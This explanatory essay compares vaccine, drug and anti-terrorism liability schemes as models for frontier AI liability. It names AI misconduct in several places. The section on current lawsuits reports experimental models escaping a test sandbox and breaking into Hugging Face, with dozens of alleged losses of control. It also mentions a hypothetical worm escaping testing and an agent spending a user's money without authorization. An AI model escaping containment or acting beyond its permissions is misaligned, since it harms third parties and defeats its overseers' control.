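# Liability and compensation schemes for vaccines, drugs and other dangerous products as models for frontier AI

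## What liability rules do, and why AI is compared with other dangerous products

Liability rules determine who pays when an activity or a product harms someone. Most cases fall under tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for money. For a few products, lawmakers decided that ordinary lawsuits worked badly and created other schemes. Childhood vaccines in the United States have a compensation fund, makers of emergency medicines have legal protection from lawsuits, and the oil industry pays into shared funds for spills. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no such scheme. A small number of developers make these models, courts have hardly begun to rule on them, and many experts fear that they could do very large harm. People who want to decide who would pay before that happens have looked to the older schemes for a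 model.

### The legal terms

Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist, and the cyclist brings a tort claim, suing the delivery company for the hospital bill and lost wages. In most such cases the cyclist has to prove negligence, meaning that the driver or the company failed to take reasonable care. For example, the driver may have been reading a text message, or the company may have skipped a brake inspection. If the van slid on ice that no careful driver would have seen, the company owes nothing.

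Strict liability removes the requirement to prove carelessness. A quarry whose blasting throws a rock through a neighbour's roof pays for the roof, however carefully its workers set the charges. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities. To decide what belongs on the list, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) observes that courts are slow to add to the list.

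Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a product that is defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. A space heater that tips over easily and starts a fire has a defective design, even if every unit was built to specification. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mixture, close to strict liability in some states and to negligence in others. This is more accurate than calling it strict, as lawyers often do.

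The injured person must also prove causation under any of these standards. Someone who has a stroke two weeks after starting a new drug must show that the stroke would not have happened without the drug. Courts usually also require that the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm. When several parties contributed to one injury, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full damages from any of them. If two factories poison the same well and one goes bankrupt, the other pays for everything. Many states have limited this rule, so a defendant often owes only its own share.

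Some rules bar lawsuits or limit the damages they can yield. Immunity stops injured people from suing a protected party. Under the PREP Act, a 2005 US law on emergency medicines, a patient injured by a covered pandemic vaccine cannot sue its maker, with one narrow exception. Preemption means that federal law displaces conflicting state law. For example, federal law requires the maker of a generic drug to copy the brand-name label, so a patient cannot win damages under state law for the lack of a stronger warning on the generic label. A liability cap limits what a liable party must pay. Under a $100 million cap, the victims of an explosion that causes $250 million in damage are left $150 million short unless someone, usually the government, has agreed to cover the rest.

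No-fault compensation replaces the lawsuit with a claim on a fund or an insurer. A machinist who loses a finger in a press collects workers' compensation without having to prove that anyone was at fault, and in exchange usually gives up the right to sue the employer.

### Deterring, compensating, and the firm that cannot pay

Liability rules compensate people by making whoever caused a harm pay whoever suffered it. They also deter harm, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. An award of damages does both, but some other policies do only one. A fine paid to the state treasury deters firms but doesn't compensate anyone. Injured people can be compensated through a taxpayer-funded pension, but then the careless firm pays nothing.

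Liability gives a firm too little reason to take precautions when the harm it could cause exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion harm, and a $40 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, so it is worth its cost. A firm that could pay the full $10 billion, and was certain that a court would make it do so, would take the precaution.

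A firm worth $2 billion that faces the same choice can lose at most $2 billion. Its expected loss is $20 million without the precaution (1% of $2 billion) and $10 million with it (0.5% of $2 billion), so it will not spend $40 million to save $10 million. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. On these figures, the precaution pays for itself only if the firm is worth at least $8 billion.

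That calculation assumes strict liability. Under a perfectly enforced negligence rule, a firm that buys the precaution owes nothing because it has been careful. Buying then saves the firm the whole $20 million, but that is still only half the precaution's price. The problem remains even though the leading developers are worth far more than $2 billion. If every figure were a hundred times larger, a company worth $200 billion would turn down a $4 billion precaution against a $1 trillion harm.

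Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give a company enough financial reason to avoid harms larger than its own resources, so they propose safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes compulsory insurance, which turns a remote and uncertain loss into a premium that the developer has to pay now. Trout also argues for insurance on the grounds that the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risk, and so will give too little weight even to losses they could afford.

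Trout would also cap liability. The argument is that bankruptcy already limits what a firm can pay, so a legal ceiling well above the firm's worth, with insurance to match, would leave more money for victims than nominally unlimited liability. This depends on insurers being willing to cover an event with no claims history. Trout expects them to pool their capacity and model the risk directly instead of relying on past losses.

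### What a person harmed by frontier AI can sue for

Congress is considering bills, but no federal liability rule for frontier AI is in force in late 2026. An injured person in the United States therefore relies mainly on state tort law, which applies without a special AI statute. The California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 AI bill restates the state's general rule that people are liable for injuries they cause to others by failing to use ordinary care. A developer that is careless in building, storing or releasing a model can owe damages for the resulting bodily injuries and property damage. Harm done through computers can cause purely financial loss, which is harder to recover because negligence law in most states does not generally cover it.

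A claim that does not require proof of carelessness is less certain to succeed. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably treat frontier development as abnormally dangerous, but they do not expect courts to do so readily. Product liability depends on whether a model counts as a "product", and in 2024 software usually did not count unless it came inside a physical object. Plaintiffs are now disputing this. Florida sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on June 1, 2026, and called the chatbot a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Florida pleads negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks damages as well as civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

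Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault.

Much of this is now before the courts because of an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, experimental OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that the incident involved about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the intruders reached five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing models and applications were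 unaffected.

Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar incident, in which researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable for negligence. The July incident involved a similar escape but no worldwide damage. Tort awards depend on the damage done, so Hugging Face could sue for its own losses from the break-in but not for what a worse break-in might have cost everyone else.

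California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He says OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control, 27 of which it had disclosed publicly.

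The remedies Xinhua lists are court orders to stop the practices and abate the nuisance, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, restitution of money or property improperly obtained, and surrender of any profits from the violations. The list does not include damages for Hugging Face or its customers, so the suit is almost entirely about deterrence. How much the penalties deter depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a violation for every user who saw a misleading statement, they could be enormous. Under either count, the court orders may matter more than the penalties.

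OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a negligence case, that reply could help OpenAI, because courts consider industry practice when they decide what reasonable care is, but it would also make it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Bonta already describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

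A private suit over the same incident also does not seek compensation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on September 29 under the Unfair Competition Law and California's computer access and fraud statutes. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group wants an injunction against unauthorized access to other people's computers. The group's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes such an order would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models.

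California's main safety statute for frontier developers, SB 53, has required major developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them since January 2026, but it does not compensate victims either. The frameworks must address catastrophic risks, which Fortune (2026) describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law could still help an injured person indirectly. Courts often treat the breach of a protective statute as strong evidence of negligence, and a developer that ignored its own published framework would have to justify doing so.

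Many victims would be unable to prove a claim against an AI developer. If a thief uses a model to steal a woman's bank login, van der Merwe and colleagues point out, she may never learn that AI was involved. If she does, she has to separate the developer's conduct from that of the thief and whoever adapted the model. The usual modern rule is that a third party's misuse relieves the developer of liability only if the misuse was unforeseeable. But states have disagreed about how far gun makers are liable for shootings, and they could disagree about AI too. Most tort claims settle before judgment, and the rest can take years, so precedents will come slowly.

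### Six questions and six positions

Nuclear power is the usual comparison for frontier AI, and Trout's proposal is based on it. A reactor accident is a single event at a known site, with one operator responsible. Drugs and vaccines, by contrast, go to millions of people and injure a scattered few, and someone has to distinguish those injuries from illnesses that would have happened anyway. AI could cause harm in either pattern, so it makes sense to consider more than one model for liability.

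Most of the differences between schemes show up in the answers to six questions. The table gives the answers for ordinary tort law first, because every other scheme departs from it.

| Question | Ordinary US tort law, applied to frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Which harms does it cover? | Mainly bodily injury and property damage; seldom diffuse harms such as election interference |
| Who pays? | Whichever developer, business or user the court holds responsible |
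| Must the victim prove fault? | Usually |
| How does the victim show cause? | With evidence, case by case |
| Is there a ceiling, and who pays above it? | Generally no legal ceiling; in practice the defendant's assets and insurance set one, and nobody pays above it |
| Can victims still sue? | Yes, and most have no other route |

People who want different liability rules for frontier AI, or want to add to the existing ones, hold six main positions. These overlap, and a person can hold more than one. Strict liability and a shared fund, for example, work well together.

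- The childhood vaccine position: a no-fault fund pays the injured and largely replaces lawsuits, as the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) has done for routine vaccines since the 1980s.
- The pandemic medicine position: developers that meet set conditions receive immunity, on the pattern of the PREP Act.
- The prescription drug position: a government agency approves a model before release, and people whom it harms can still go to court.
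- The position that keeps both routes open: a fund pays without proof of fault, and the injured keep their right to sue.
- The strict liability position: developers pay for the harm that exceptionally dangerous systems do, however careful they were, where opponents would require proof of negligence.
- The shared fund position: developers pool money for losses too large for any one of them, and the government may stand behind the pool, as lawmakers have arranged in various forms for oil spills, space launches and terrorism.

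## The childhood vaccine model: a compensation fund in place of lawsuits

Supporters of the childhood vaccine model would protect AI developers from most lawsuits in exchange for a no-fault scheme that compensates people injured by their products. At its best, this benefits both sides, because people who could never prove negligence receive compensation and developers pay a predictable charge instead of facing unpredictable verdicts. The model is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), which grew out of twelve years of disputes over who should pay when a useful vaccine injures a few of the people who take it.

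### From Reyes to the 1986 Act

The trouble began in 1974, when a federal appeals court held in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* that the maker of a polio vaccine was liable for failing to warn the people who received it. Wyeth had printed the risk in the package insert and argued that it could rely on the nurse who gave the vaccine. That defence often works for prescription drugs, because a doctor weighs the risks for each patient. It failed in *Reyes* largely because a county health clinic had given the vaccine, with no private doctor involved. *Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury* (Apolinsky and Van Detta, 2010) recounts that the judges also saw a strong argument for treating these rare but predictable injuries as a cost of doing business, which the manufacturer could recover through higher prices.

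In January 1976 four cases of swine flu appeared at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. President Ford's administration feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and asked Congress to pay for vaccinating the whole country. Insurers declined to cover the manufacturers, mainly because of *Reyes*. A bill introduced in June would have made the government reimburse the manufacturers' losses, but Congress did not act on it, and the manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. Congress relented later that summer, after an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia, had frightened the public.

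Under the law it passed, an injured person sued the United States instead of the manufacturer or the clinic. The person could use any legal theory that would have worked against either of them, including strict liability. The courts treated this as no-fault compensation, so anyone who proved that the vaccine had caused the injury won. The law set no limit on awards. If a manufacturer had been negligent, the government could recover the money from it.

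About 40 million Americans took the vaccine in two months. The pandemic never came, and the government halted the campaign because the vaccine raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis. Vaccinated people developed it at seven times the rate of everyone else. Apolinsky and Van Detta report that the government had paid these patients more than $90 million by 1985.

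The next crisis concerned DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which many parents blamed for their children's disabilities. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), plaintiffs filed nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine. Apolinsky and Van Detta say lawsuits were part of the reason manufacturers left the market, but less important than high production costs and low profits. Families were unhappy too, because suing was expensive and the outcome depended heavily on the state they lived in.

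Congress responded to both complaints with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the VICP. As in 1976, people could claim against the government without proving fault. But this time a tax on vaccines covered the cost, the law limited some payments, and claimants who disliked the result could still sue a manufacturer, though on fewer grounds.

### One claim through the programme

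Hannah Bruesewitz was about six months old when her paediatrician gave her a dose of DTP in April 1992. She began to have seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 over the next month. Her doctors eventually diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay. In April 1995 her parents filed a petition with the VICP.

A petition names the secretary of health and human services as the opposing party, not the vaccine's maker. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that Congress created the Office of Special Masters, part of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, to decide these cases. Anyone who wants more than $1,000 has to file a petition there before suing a manufacturer. A special master decides the case without a jury and needs no medical training. The statute allows 240 days for a decision, with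 limited exceptions, but the Bruesewitzes waited more than seven years.

The special master starts from the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination the first symptom must appear. If a child has anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, her parents have to prove that she had the vaccine, that her reaction meets the table's definition and that it started within the listed time. The special master then presumes that the vaccine caused the reaction unless the government proves another cause, such as a peanut she ate.

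The Bruesewitzes claimed that Hannah had two injuries listed in the table, residual seizure disorder and encephalopathy (a disease of the brain). The special master rejected their claim.

Families can also claim for an injury that is not on the table, or that began outside the listed time, but then they have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Since *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, a 2005 appeals court decision, this has required three things:

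- a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury;
- a logical sequence of cause and effect, showing that the vaccine was the reason for this particular injury;
- a gap between vaccination and injury that fits the theory.

The claimant must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. Ordinary courts apply the same standard but usually expect expert testimony backed by epidemiology or other rigorous studies. In *Althen*, the court accepted that a tetanus vaccine had caused a woman's optic neuritis, an inflammation of the nerve behind the eye, although she had no published research confirming the link.

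Whoever controls the table has great influence over who gets paid, because an injury on the table is much easier to claim for. The health secretary can add or delete injuries and change the time limits, after consulting an advisory commission, holding a hearing and taking public comments. The statute does not expressly let the secretary remove a whole vaccine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. For a vaccine to be added, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention must recommend it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress must approve a tax on it, and the secretary must issue a regulation.

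A successful claimant receives medical and rehabilitation costs, special education, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. If the injured person has died, the estate receives a $250,000 death benefit. The law does not cap the total, so a child who needs lifelong care can receive millions of dollars. The VICP pays only for what insurance and other public programmes do not cover, and it never awards punitive damages (extra sums that punish a defendant). The two $250,000 amounts have not changed since 1986, while consumer prices have roughly tripled.

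The fund pays the claimant's lawyer separately, so legal fees do not come out of the award. It also pays lawyers who lose, as long as the claim was not frivolous. The Bruesewitzes lost their claim but still received $126,800 for legal fees and costs. A scheme that copied this one but paid only winning lawyers would leave people with hard-to-prove injuries struggling to find a lawyer.

After the judgment, claimants can either accept it and give up the right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and go to court. In the Bruesewitz case, the US government told the Supreme Court that 99.8% of successful claimants had accepted.

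The fund's money comes from a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed at $2.25 a dose. Every manufacturer pays the same rate, whatever its safety record. The fund held about $4.7 billion on November 30, 2025 (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*).

### What Bruesewitz v. Wyeth closed off

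Hannah's parents rejected the judgment and sued in October 2005, claiming that the DTP vaccine had a defective design. Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, relied on a clause in the 1986 Act that protects a manufacturer from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. The parties disagreed about whether a side effect counts as unavoidable if a safer design would have prevented it.

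The Supreme Court ruled for Wyeth by six votes to two in 2011. Justice Scalia's majority opinion takes the vaccine's design as given, so any side effect that remains after proper manufacture and warnings counts as unavoidable. Federal law therefore preempts every design claim over a vaccine's side effects. Scalia also argued that manufacturers had accepted a tax under the Act in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Design claims are the hardest kind to predict, so manufacturers would have had little reason to return to the market if they were taxed but still exposed to those claims.

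Families can still sue over a badly made batch or an inadequate warning, though the 1986 Act also narrowed warning claims. A manufacturer that follows federal labelling rules is presumed to have given adequate warning, and it no longer has the duty to warn patients directly that *Reyes* imposed.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, objected that the ruling left a "regulatory vacuum". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but it does not ask whether the manufacturer could have designed a safer one. No federal law requires a manufacturer to improve a vaccine as science advances. Design lawsuits had pressed manufacturers to do so, and competition could not easily replace that pressure, since most routine childhood vaccines had only one or two makers. She would have allowed these suits only when a feasible design would have avoided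 the injury without making the vaccine less useful or more expensive. The majority replied that Congress had given the job of improving vaccines to federal agencies, which monitor side effects, fund research and can revoke a licence.

Sotomayor's objection would be stronger against a similar rule for AI. Defective manufacture is a real danger with vaccines because one batch can differ from another, but copies of an AI model are identical. A developer's mistakes would mostly be in design, such as what it trains the model to do and which safeguards it builds, so a rule that barred design claims would bar most of the serious ones. The FDA, whatever its limits, also examines a vaccine's design before anyone can sell it, and frontier AI has no equivalent review.

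### Proposals for AI

Interest in no-fault compensation for AI goes back at least to the debate over self-driving cars. Funkhouser argued in 2013 that these cars needed a new approach to product liability. In 2019 Yoshikawa proposed a universal no-fault insurance scheme for personal injuries to share the costs of AI. In 2021 Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argued for no-fault compensation in AI-assisted health care.

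Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* builds on this work and takes the VICP as its model. The proposal covers AI systems in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test new products in real conditions under a regulator's supervision, with some of the usual rules suspended. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2015, and the EU's AI Act requires them for AI. Tran compares five sandbox schemes and finds none in which the government accepts liability for harm; Utah's expressly rules it out.

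Tran starts from the premise that a sandbox weakens ordinary lawsuits. Suppose a regulator lets a lender test an AI credit system without the bias audit the law normally requires, and the system wrongly rejects hundreds of applicants. In a negligence suit, the applicants would cite the missing audit as evidence of carelessness, but the lender could answer that the regulator had waived it. The applicants would also struggle to find out why the system rejected them and which of the several companies behind it was responsible. Tran does not think strict liability solves the problem, because it makes firms pay for behaviour they could not foresee or control and could ruin small ones.

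Tran thinks the state should pay because it helped to create the risk. The state designs the sandbox, decides which rules to relax, often supplies the tests, supervises the trial and promotes the technology as a public benefit. Governments that encourage vaccination accept a similar responsibility for the few people whom vaccines injure. A public fund would also help small firms, especially in poorer countries, take part in trials, and Tran expects it to increase public trust.

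The closest precedent for this argument is the 1976 swine flu law, which Tran does not discuss. Congress let people sue the United States because of the government's "unique role" in planning and running the campaign. A tax on the product funds the VICP, whereas Tran wants public money. Public money is a reasonable way to pay for a trial that the state has designed and supervised. It is much harder to justify for a frontier model that a rich company trains and sells on its own initiative, and concern for small firms does not justify it in that case either.

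Tran concedes that liability rules have not yet demonstrably held back AI. The fund would therefore be a precaution, whereas Congress acted in 1986 after vaccine makers had left the market. It is also unclear how far Tran wants the fund to replace lawsuits. *Who Foots the Bill?* describes a fund that works alongside existing strict liability. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) leaves open whether the fund should supplement lawsuits or replace them, and how government and industry should divide the cost.

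Haykel (2025) considers a fund for a wider range of products in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation on harm by AI agents. The "stick" is tort liability, the "carrot" is immunity for developers that accept audits or disclose more about their systems, and the "net" is no-fault compensation. Haykel is most interested in combining the three. One combination would give immunity only to developers that submit to outside audits and join a compensation fund, which is closer to the 1986 trade than anything in Tran's papers.

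The net would need a schedule of payments for each type of harm, such as money an agent spends without permission or business a company loses through an agent's mistake. Claimants would have to show only that the harm happened and was of a covered type. Haykel sees several obstacles. Nobody has enough data on how often agents cause harm, or how much, to set developers' contributions. If joining is voluntary, developers with the safest products may stay out to avoid subsidizing the rest, which raises contributions for those that remain. The VICP avoids that problem by taxing every dose. To gather the missing data, Haykel suggests a federal incident-reporting system and small pilot schemes in areas such as financial services.

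| Question | VICP | Tran's sandbox fund | Haykel's "net" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms does it cover? | Injuries from listed vaccines | Harm from AI systems tested in sandboxes | Listed types of harm by AI agents, leaving catastrophes aside |
| Who pays? | Vaccine makers and buyers, through a tax on each dose | The state, perhaps with industry | Developers, through contributions |
| Must the victim prove fault? | No | No | No |
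| How does the victim show cause? | With the injury table, or else the *Althen* test | By linking the harm to the AI system; no test specified | By showing that the harm fits a covered category |
| Is there a ceiling, and who pays above it? | $250,000 each for pain and suffering and for death; no overall ceiling | Not specified | Payment schedules would set one |
| Can victims still sue? | Yes, after using the programme, but not over design | Left open | Depends on the version; perhaps for severe harm |

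### An AI injury in a vaccine-style fund

Suppose Congress copies the VICP to create a fund for AI injuries. A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI health assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin, but the assistant tells her that a week of it is fine. On the fifth day she goes to hospital with a bleeding stomach. A small company built the assistant on a frontier developer's model.

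Filing the claim is fairly easy because she does not have to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in the small company's instructions to it, a question that could have defeated a negligence suit. She needs a record of the conversation, as a vaccine claimant needs a record of the vaccination, so the law would have to require companies to store conversations.

The injury table will help her only if it has an entry that fits. Researchers can draw up entries for a vaccine because millions of people receive the same product on a known date. They can compare illness rates in people who did and did not receive it. That is how they found the sevenfold rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome in 1976. An AI assistant gives different answers to different people, and the model behind it may change every few months. Officials could list bleeding that follows advice to combine warfarin and ibuprofen,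 but they could not list every dangerous answer in advance.

Without an entry, she has to meet something like the *Althen* test. Two parts of it are straightforward, since doctors understand how the drugs together cause bleeding and five days is a plausible delay. The hardest part is showing the sequence of cause and effect, because advice, unlike a vaccine that acts directly on the body, harms only someone who follows it. Her doctors can say that the ibuprofen contributed to the bleeding, but not that she took it because of the assistant. She may have already decided to take it, or always taken it for her back. The special master would have to judge her account of her reasons, with the conversation as the main evidence.

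The fund's designers would also have to decide which harms it covers. The VICP covers side effects even when the vaccine worked as intended. An AI fund on the same principle would pay even if the assistant had given sound advice and the patient had suffered a rare reaction, and it would start to resemble general health insurance. If it paid only for bad advice, someone would have to decide what good advice would have been, which would bring back much of the argument about fault.

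Harm that an agent does directly is easier to handle. Haykel describes how OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his authorization in February 2025. The payment record shows what happened, when, and exactly how much he lost. Haykel's suggested pilot, for unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount, would suit such cases well. But a developer could refund most losses of that size without a fund, and people with injuries like the woman's need one most.

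### Keeping developers careful

The main objection to the vaccine model is that it protects companies from the consequences of their carelessness. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. criticized vaccine makers' legal protections as US health secretary in July 2025, and has argued that the VICP removes their incentive to make vaccines safe, according to Axios' *RFK Jr. targets vaccine makers' federal liability protections* (2025). Axios also notes that he has repeatedly promoted the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism, but the argument about incentives does not depend on it. Sotomayor made a similar argument about incentives, and Haykel warns that AI developers may spend too little on safety if a collective fund pays for the harm. A House bill, H.R. 1432, would remove vaccine makers' protections altogether, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy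 Moves*.

Charging riskier developers more would answer much of the objection. Suppose two developers have the same number of users. In one year, the fund pays $90 million for injuries caused by the first developer's models and $10 million for injuries caused by the second's. The first could prevent $40 million worth of those injuries each year by spending $25 million on better safeguards, which would be worthwhile.

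If the two split the fund's costs equally, each pays $50 million. If the first developer spends $25 million on the safeguards, the total falls from $100 million to $60 million and each pays $30 million. The first developer would save only $20 million, less than the safeguards cost, so it has no financial reason to buy them. The other $20 million in savings would go to its competitor. If each developer pays for the injuries its own models cause, the first saves the full $40 million and buys the safeguards. Under a fixed tax like the VICP's, it would save nothing.

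Such a levy needs good records of which developer's models caused which injuries. These records would build up quickly for small, frequent harms, especially with the incident reporting that Haykel recommends. When a harm involves several companies, as with the health assistant, the fund would have to divide the charge between them, but the victim would not have to wait while they argued over their shares.

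A fund can also pay the victim and then recover the money from a careless developer. The 1976 swine flu law allowed the government to do this, and Haykel cites the federal oil spill fund as a current example. The fund and the developer still have to resolve any dispute about negligence, but the victim has already been paid, and the fund can afford better lawyers and experts than she could. The drawback is that developers would get less of the certainty that attracts them to a compensation fund.

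Haykel also suggests leaving the most serious injuries to the courts. Twelve states have no-fault car insurance, which typically lets people sue if their injuries pass a threshold. With a similar rule for AI, developers could still face large verdicts where their carelessness could do the most damage. But developers worry most about those cases, so they would have less reason to support the fund.

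Tran argues that the law can compensate people and deter firms by separate means. A fund could pay the injured while regulators punished unsafe conduct, and the fund's claims data could show regulators which products were causing harm. Tran also expects firms to be more open about accidents if they are less afraid of being sued. That seems plausible, but the suggestion that a fund would also make firms assess risks more carefully is hard to accept if taxpayers are paying for it. A sandbox may also suspend fines, and the regulator would then need another way to punish careless firms.

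None of these remedies deals well with a very large and unprecedented harm. A developer's levy, like the premiums in Trout's insurance proposal, would have to be based on a forecast of the risk. The fund would also need far more money than the VICP, whose balance would cover less than half of a $10 billion loss.

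## The pandemic medicine model: immunity for developers who meet conditions

Under the childhood vaccine model, a compensation fund replaces most lawsuits. Supporters of the pandemic medicine model also want to protect developers from lawsuits, but only if the developers meet stated safety or disclosure conditions. Injured people could not sue a developer that met the conditions unless it caused the harm recklessly or on purpose. Two federal laws offer precedents. The PREP Act of 2005 gives immunity to makers of emergency medicines, and the SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of firms that sell anti-terrorism technology.

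### How the PREP Act works

In spring 2026 people aboard the cruise ship M/V Hondius fell ill with Andes virus, a hantavirus that can spread from person to person. Three had died by May 8, and the US government brought 18 passengers home. No approved drug or vaccine existed. About 38% of patients who develop severe respiratory symptoms die, so a company that offered an experimental treatment could expect some patients to die even if the treatment did no harm, and it might be sued over those deaths. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded with a declaration under the PREP Act.

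To issue a declaration, the health secretary must find that a disease is a public health emergency or that there is a "credible risk" of its becoming one. The declaration specifies the disease, the products, the people and places covered, and the dates. According to HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026), the Andes virus declaration relied on a finding of credible risk. It covered voluntary use of experimental products by people possibly exposed on the ship and their close contacts. It ran until July 18, with an extra month for winding down.

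The secretary has wide discretion. The PREP Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the secretary to consider how desirable it is to encourage a product's development and use, and bars courts from reviewing the decision. A declaration does not depend on any other emergency declaration, according to *Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act*, a summary by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. The COVID-19 public health emergency ended in May 2023. HHS still extended the immunity in December 2024, through 2029, because COVID-19 might become an emergency again, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden HHS Extends Covid Vaccine Liability Shield Through 2029* (2024) reports.

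The immunity covers manufacturers and their suppliers, distributors, the officials who plan a campaign, and the health workers who give the product. In nearly every case the product needs permission from the FDA, whether full approval, emergency authorization or clearance for human trials.

Once the declaration is in force, injured people cannot sue any of these parties under state or federal law for losses the product causes, including death, mental injury and damage to a business. This applies even when the party was negligent. HHS gives the examples of a manufacturer that is negligent in creating a vaccine and a health worker who negligently prescribes the wrong dose.

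The only exception to this immunity is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. Congress specified that this standard is harder to meet than recklessness. The evidence must be "clear and convincing", which is more than civil cases usually require. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. can hear the case, and the plaintiff cannot demand the company's internal documents until that court has ruled on any motion to dismiss.

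Manufacturers are also protected when the FDA regulates the conduct in question, because that conduct cannot count as wilful misconduct unless the government has taken enforcement action and obtained a remedy, such as a conviction, a recall or a civil payment. A company that hid bad test results would therefore be safe from patients' lawsuits until the government found out and obtained a remedy.

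### What injured patients get instead

Patients who cannot sue can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), run by the Health Resources and Services Administration, part of HHS. They generally have to apply within one year of receiving the product, so a patient whose first symptoms appear after 13 months is too late. A VICP claimant, by contrast, usually has three years from the first symptom.

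According to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025), the programme covers only deaths and serious physical injuries, broadly those that warrant hospital treatment or cause significant disability. If an injury is not on one of the programme's injury tables, the patient needs "compelling, reliable, [and] valid" medical and scientific evidence of a direct link between the product and the injury, a much harder test than the VICP's "more likely than not". HHS had no table for COVID-19 products when it announced plans to draft one, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*.

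The agency's own medical staff decide whether a patient is eligible. An unsuccessful applicant can ask the agency to reconsider but cannot appeal to a court. The programme pays medical bills that insurance did not cover, lost income of up to $50,000 a year and a death benefit (a standard maximum of $448,575 in 2025). Unlike the VICP, it pays nothing for pain and suffering or legal fees. Congress provides the money, so the manufacturer pays neither damages nor a levy. By April 2025 the programme had decided 4,111 COVID-19 claims and found only 67 eligible for compensation.

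### The SAFETY Act: review, insurance and a ceiling

Congress passed the SAFETY Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it worried that the risk of lawsuits would lead companies to keep useful security products off the market. A company that sold a few million dollars' worth of baggage scanners, for example, could face claims for hundreds of deaths if one scanner missed a bomb.

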